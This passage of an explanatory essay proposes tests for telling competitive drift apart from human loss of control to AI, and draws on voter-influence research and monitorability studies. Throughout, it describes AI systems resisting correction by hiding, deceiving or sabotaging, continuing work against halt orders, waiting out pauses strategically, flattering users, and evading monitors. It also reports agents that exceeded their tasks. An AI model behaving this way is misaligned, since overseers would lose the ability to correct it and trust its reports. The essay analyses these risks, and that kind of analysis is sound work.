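| Writing software | The customer | Tests, which can miss hidden flaws | Programmers who understand the code |
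| Building the next AI model | Developers, though the current model could influence the result | Tests, which models may recognise | A way to stop without losing to rivals |
| Distributing an economy's resources | The AI, unless laws fix the aims | Complaints and elections | Enough power to overrule those who benefit |

The ability to take a job back from an AI can be worth more than the AI's extra skill. Suppose people get 80 points of benefit a year from doing a job themselves. An AI would get them 95, but there is a 10% chance that its goals are wrong and it would get them nothing. Over 50 years, people working alone would get 4,000 points, while handing over the job permanently would get them 4,275 on average. If they could recognise a bad AI after a year and take the job back, the average would be 4,667. Being able to take the job back would then account for 392 of the 667 points gained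 over working alone.

A bad AI might be hard to recognise. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. They could then still have the legal right to overrule AI but not know when to use it.

Many reversible decisions can also add up to an irreversible one. A country might manage to take back driving from AI within a year, but if it had to take back driving, farming, medicine and tax collection at the same time, people might starve before it finished. Autopilots do most of the flying on airliners, but pilots still practise flying by hand in simulators, and other professions could keep up their skills in a similar way. But a company that keeps 100 programmers in case its AI fails will have higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and if competition drives the careful companies out of business,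 nobody will be left who knows how to take over.

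## Observations that would tell the two accounts apart

A country may become unable to manage without AI because competition drove out the companies that kept human staff in reserve, or because AI systems worked to make themselves hard to replace. Someone who saw only the result could not tell which had happened.

An observation helps to tell the two accounts apart only if it is much more likely under one than under the other. Many supposed signs of lost control fit both. Early farmers seem to have eaten worse than foragers, long before AI existed, so an unwanted outcome doesn't point to AI. Rapid change doesn't either, because in Granovetter's model one early buyer can set off a whole town's purchases. Majorities can also fail to get their way under either account. Most of the students whom Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed would have preferred a world without TikTok.

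### Five tests and their predictions

| Test | If the change is unsteered | If people have lost control to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Halt: all developers and governments agree to stop an activity | It stops, apart from some cheating by people | AI systems keep it going against orders |
| Replacement: an AI that does what its users intend takes over the job | Little changes, because users face the same rivals and incentives | The outcome changes a great deal |
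| Correction: operators retrain, restrict or switch off the AI systems | The systems comply, though people who profit from them may object | The systems hide, deceive or sabotage |
| Goals: researchers look for one aim behind many outcomes | Outcomes reflect a mixture of human aims, competition and accident | Outcomes serve a consistent aim that no person holds |
| Influence: researchers follow what the most powerful people can achieve | Presidents and chief executives keep much of their influence | Even they lose most of it |

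The halt test assumes that everyone has agreed to stop, but getting that agreement is usually the hard part of controlling unsteered change. After governments agreed to phase out CFCs, the factories did not keep making them on their own. But a halt can also fail because people depend on the activity. A worldwide ban on farming would soon collapse because hungry people would plant crops, even if no AI were involved. When a halt fails, investigators therefore need to find out whether people restarted the activity or machines continued it.

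The replacement test could be used if AI dispatchers at several delivery companies all started scheduling drivers without lunch breaks. One company could give the job to a human dispatcher with the same instructions and cost target. If the drivers still get no breaks, the likely cause is the target, or the competition that led the company to set it. If the breaks return, the AI was probably doing something its users hadn't intended. Using a person avoids circularity, because the company would have to know that a replacement AI was trustworthy before relying on the comparison. The test doesn't work for an AI that makes a million decisions an hour, because no person could do its job.

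An AI's resistance to correction is evidence that people have lost control of it only if nobody asked it to resist. Companies have often fought to keep a profitable technology going, and an AI that helps its owner fight a regulator is doing what the owner wants. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face went beyond what their owner wanted, but people regained control of them.

The goals test is easy to misread because competition can produce changes that look purposeful. Someone watching farming spread over several thousand years might have concluded that something wanted more grain per acre. A better sign of a goal would be a pattern that harms everyone who follows it. Competition tends to eliminate such patterns, and cultural drift should take different places in different directions. Suppose that AI systems at rival companies in several countries all kept buying computing power that none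 of the companies needed, and found new ways to buy it after managers blocked the old ones. Neither competition nor drift would explain this well. A flaw in a widely used model could explain the purchases, but probably not the search for new ways to make them.

If the most powerful people lost influence, that would be a break with the past, but it would not show that any AI had disobeyed, because gradual disempowerment could cause it too. The test also needs to cover people with less power because, as Chin and colleagues point out, one group can control a situation while another has lost control of it. If a few leaders gained influence while everyone else lost it, the more likely explanation would be that people had used AI to concentrate power.

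### What a successful halt would show

Some illustrative numbers show how much a test could change someone's mind. Suppose that a halt succeeds with probability 0.9 if the change is unsteered and 0.3 if people have lost control to AI. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives

odds after the test = odds before the test × (0.9 / 0.3).

If the halt succeeds, someone who began with even odds should think unsteered change three times as likely as AI loss of control, a probability of 75%. If the halt fails, they should think AI loss of control seven times as likely, because the probability of failure is 0.1 under unsteered change and 0.7 under AI loss of control. A failure shifts the odds more than a success because failure is less likely under unsteered change than success is under AI loss of control.

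People who start with different odds can accept these numbers and still disagree afterwards. After a success, someone who began at 9 to 1 in favour of unsteered change would be at 27 to 1, while someone who began at 1 to 9 would be at 1 to 3.

The 0.3 figure is the most doubtful. AI systems outside human control might fail to foresee a halt, or might depend on power stations that people could still shut down. They might also stop on purpose, because a system that expected its developers to restart it in six months would have little reason to reveal itself by resisting. If this possibility raised the chance of a successful halt under AI loss of control to 0.8, a successful halt would move even odds to only about 1.1 to 1. A halt with no announced end would therefore be more informative than a short pause.

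Several tests together can give stronger evidence, but only if their results are independent. For example, someone who put the odds at 3 to 1 in favour of unsteered change after a halt could move to 6 to 1 if a replacement test favoured it by 2 to 1. The halt and correction tests are harder to combine, because an AI patient enough to accept a halt might also accept retraining while people were watching.

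### How much influence voters had before advanced AI

Researchers can't detect a fall in human influence unless they know how much people had before. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page made the best-known attempt to measure this influence, among American voters, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in government policy. For each proposed change, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and people at the 90th percentile, and recorded where interest groups stood and whether the government made the change within four years.

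The table gives the strength of the link between each group's preferences and policy, where zero means no link.

| Whose preferences | Considered alone | Allowing for the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| High-income citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence". On this view, middle-income voters get what they want mainly when richer people or interest groups also want it.

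The two income groups want such similar things, however, that it is hard to separate their influence. Their levels of support have a correlation of 0.94, or 0.78 after correcting for survey errors. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, tried the method on artificial data whose true values he had set. When he set the middle-income figure at about 0.4, the method still gave an estimate of essentially zero in more than 20% of trials. He found that the published result was only about 2.5 times as likely with a true figure of 0.03 (almost no influence) as with 0.41 (moderate influence).

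Bashir also found that the middle-income group got its way on 47% of the 185 questions where the two groups took opposite sides. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the rich win*, likewise found that the rich won 53% of disagreements. These results don't prove that the groups had equal influence, because middle-income citizens were more likely to want no change, and governments often change nothing for their own reasons.

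The political scientist Peter Enns has argued with Gilens about this for over a decade. His *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) found that policy ends up about where it would if politicians followed the middle class and ignored the affluent. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that getting the right policies by coincidence is not enough. His objection matters, since a voter who gets a tax cut only because richer people wanted it has no control over taxes.

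The latest dispute concerns another of Gilens's methods, looking only at policies where support differed between rich and poor by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this produced Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each of two groups disappears when researchers combine the groups. Some invented figures show how this can happen.

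| Policies | Support among the poor | Share that became law |
|---|---|---|
| The rich are keener | 30% | 35% |
| The rich are keener | 50% | 45% |
| The poor are keener | 50% | 25% |
| The poor are keener | 70% | 35% |

Within each pair of rows, success is 10 points higher when support among the poor is 20 points higher. But the link disappears across all four rows, because average success is 35% whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor are in favour. A researcher who pooled all four rows would conclude that the views of the poor make no difference.

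Enns found this pattern in Gilens's data. But when he simulated politicians who ignored the poor completely, the corrected method still made them appear to respond to the poor, because rich and poor preferences are so similar. He concludes that the data can't show which income group policy follows. The data do show that policy responds to the public as a whole, at least as strongly as to business groups.

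The data also can't show how much influence billionaires have. A family at the 90th percentile had an income of about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to that of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”* (2026), asked Enns whether the political conclusion had really changed, since it still seems that rich people rule. Enns agreed that influence differs between the 90th percentile and the very top, but said that surveys of people at the 90th percentile can't measure the influence of those at the very top.

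The rebuttals therefore undermine the claim that ordinary Americans had almost no influence, but don't show how much they had. How often they got their way is a more useful baseline than the disputed estimates of influence, because counting wins doesn't require separating cause from coincidence. If voters in 2030 got their way in 45% of disagreements with the rich, that would be close to normal. It would also be normal for a popular change not to happen. Even when at least 80% of middle-income Americans favoured a change, the government made it only 47% of the time.

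The baseline is too imprecise to reveal a small decline. With 185 disagreements, the 47% has a margin of error of about 7 points. Those disagreements came from 22 years of surveys. If researchers collected another 185, the middle-income share would have to drop by about 10 points before they could be fairly confident it had changed. Some of the original disagreements overlap, so the true margin is probably wider.

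### Measuring what AI does to human influence

Records of how people use AI accumulate much faster. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and outside researchers, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. AI models rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and on a test set more than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's.

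The researchers count a person as disempowered in a situation if they have false beliefs about it, make judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland. Or the person might want to save the forest but send officials an AI-written comment that doesn't say so.

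Since a transcript rarely reveals what a user values, the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. The most common severe risk was distorting the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion about government persecution. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software. Signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs, such as acting on them, appeared in 0.048% of all conversations, though many users would never come back to report what they had done.

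In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Different kinds of people may have started sending feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more.

These conversations are hard to assign to either account because users approved of them more than average. Companies that compete for users have a reason to offer an AI that gives people what they like in the moment, and such an AI would produce conversations like these. But developers who reward a model for approval may also get flattery they never intended, which is a mild form of misalignment. A company could try a replacement test by offering a model that challenges false beliefs. If its users left for a rival that flattered them, competition would be a large part of the explanation.

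The study can't detect a loss of influence that happens outside the conversation. Someone could have healthy chats with Claude while AI took over their job and made their government less dependent on them. The study also doesn't count a lost skill as disempowering in itself, as when someone who uses GPS forgets how to navigate by the stars. That is reasonable for one person, but a society that wanted to take work back from AI would need people who still had the skills.

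Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, proposes an index for culture as a whole:

*H* = *w*₁*P* + *w*₂*S* + *w*₃*R* + *w*₄*D*.

*P* is the share of widely consumed culture that people mainly created, *S* is the share of distribution decisions that people made, and *R* measures how much people interact with each other instead of with AI. *D* compares the diversity of AI-made and AI-selected culture with that of human culture. Panels of citizens would help set the weights, which add up to one. A sharp fall in any of the four measures would trigger a review, even if another rose.

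The index measures participation more than control. It would fall if people freely chose to read novels by AI, and it might stay high in a country where people did all the writing and a dictator told them what to write. It also can't distinguish between the two accounts, since participation could fall either because AI is cheaper or because AI systems are pushing people out.

Sahoo has a good reason for wanting a measure that doesn't depend on how people feel. Culture shapes what people want, so a culture that had drifted away from their interests might leave them content. A survey asking whether they felt in control would then miss the change.

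In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) note that there are no widely accepted measures for collective decisions. They model these decisions in terms of coalitions, and a small committee illustrates why that might help. If five people decide by majority vote, 16 different groups are large enough to win. If an AI takes one seat, only five all-human groups can still win. If AI takes two seats, only one can, and if it takes three, none can. Adding the third AI removes only one winning group, but it also leaves the people unable to vote the AI systems off the committee.

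Other measures mainly track how widely people use AI. The website *Tracking AI Influence*, for example, collects indicators for the economy, culture and society. Wide use is a reason to look more closely, but a country where AI does half the work could have either more or less control over its future than before.

### When monitors miss more

The correction and goals tests depend on people being able to tell what AI systems are doing and why. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, calls this monitorability. A common way to monitor an AI system is to have another AI model read the system's actions and the reasoning it writes out as it works. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, draws on 25 expert interviews to describe how such oversight could get worse.

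By December, AI models were becoming harder to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tested new models before their release and found that many of the properties that make them monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. In 96% of cases, one pre-release model considered that it might be in an alignment test.

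Poor monitoring makes it hardest to establish that control is intact, because a clean result from a worse monitor is weaker evidence. Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm in 5% of tests and catches 90% of real attempts to resist correction. A clean result then moves even odds to 9.5 to 1 against resistance (0.95 divided by 0.1). If the monitor catches only half of real attempts, a clean result moves even odds to just 1.9 to 1. An alarm from this weaker monitor would still be strong evidence, moving even odds to 10 to 1 in favour of resistance.

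The goals test probably depends most on written reasoning, which is one of the few places where a model's aims might be visible. The halt test depends on it less, because inspectors can measure whether a data centre is drawing power without reading any model's reasoning, though they still couldn't tell whether a system that stopped was only waiting. The influence test can be based on human records such as budgets and laws.

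### Tests that people can run now

The most decisive observations may come too late to use. If AI systems ignored a worldwide order to stop, people would discover that they had lost control when their attempt to regain it failed. Moon and Boudreaux describe theories in which, once human decision-making has eroded past a threshold, the skills and institutions needed to reclaim it may no longer exist.

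A test can also give a mixed result because both causes are at work. For instance, a company might break an agreement to stop because its AI adviser had exaggerated the danger that rivals were cheating. The company's fear would come from competition and the exaggeration from misalignment. Because both accounts would be partly true, the replacement test would be more useful than choosing between them. Better alignment would have helped if an honest adviser would have kept the company in the agreement, but inspectors would have been needed if the company would have cheated anyway.

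Small halts are already possible. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task required. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access and added live monitoring. On 1 October AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. OpenAI also stopped some of its work in September. These pauses are good evidence that the organisations could still stop projects they ran themselves, but weak evidence about a worldwide halt. A hospital or tax office could learn more about its dependence on AI by turning its AI systems off for a day without warning and seeing whether the staff could cope.

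Companies can also run replacement tests now, by giving the same task and incentives to people and to differently trained models. Laboratories already run correction tests, though the results would be more convincing if they came from models doing ordinary work. The goals test is harder to run today because most AI systems still work on short tasks for particular users, so a long-term aim would have had little chance to leave a pattern.

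The influence test takes the longest, so it would need to start early. Presidents, ministers, company directors and a random sample of citizens could write down what they want to achieve over the next five years and how likely they think each result would be without their efforts. Researchers could seal the lists and later compare them with what happened. A written record would protect the test from the problem Sahoo describes, because people whose wishes had changed could still see what they had wanted at the start.
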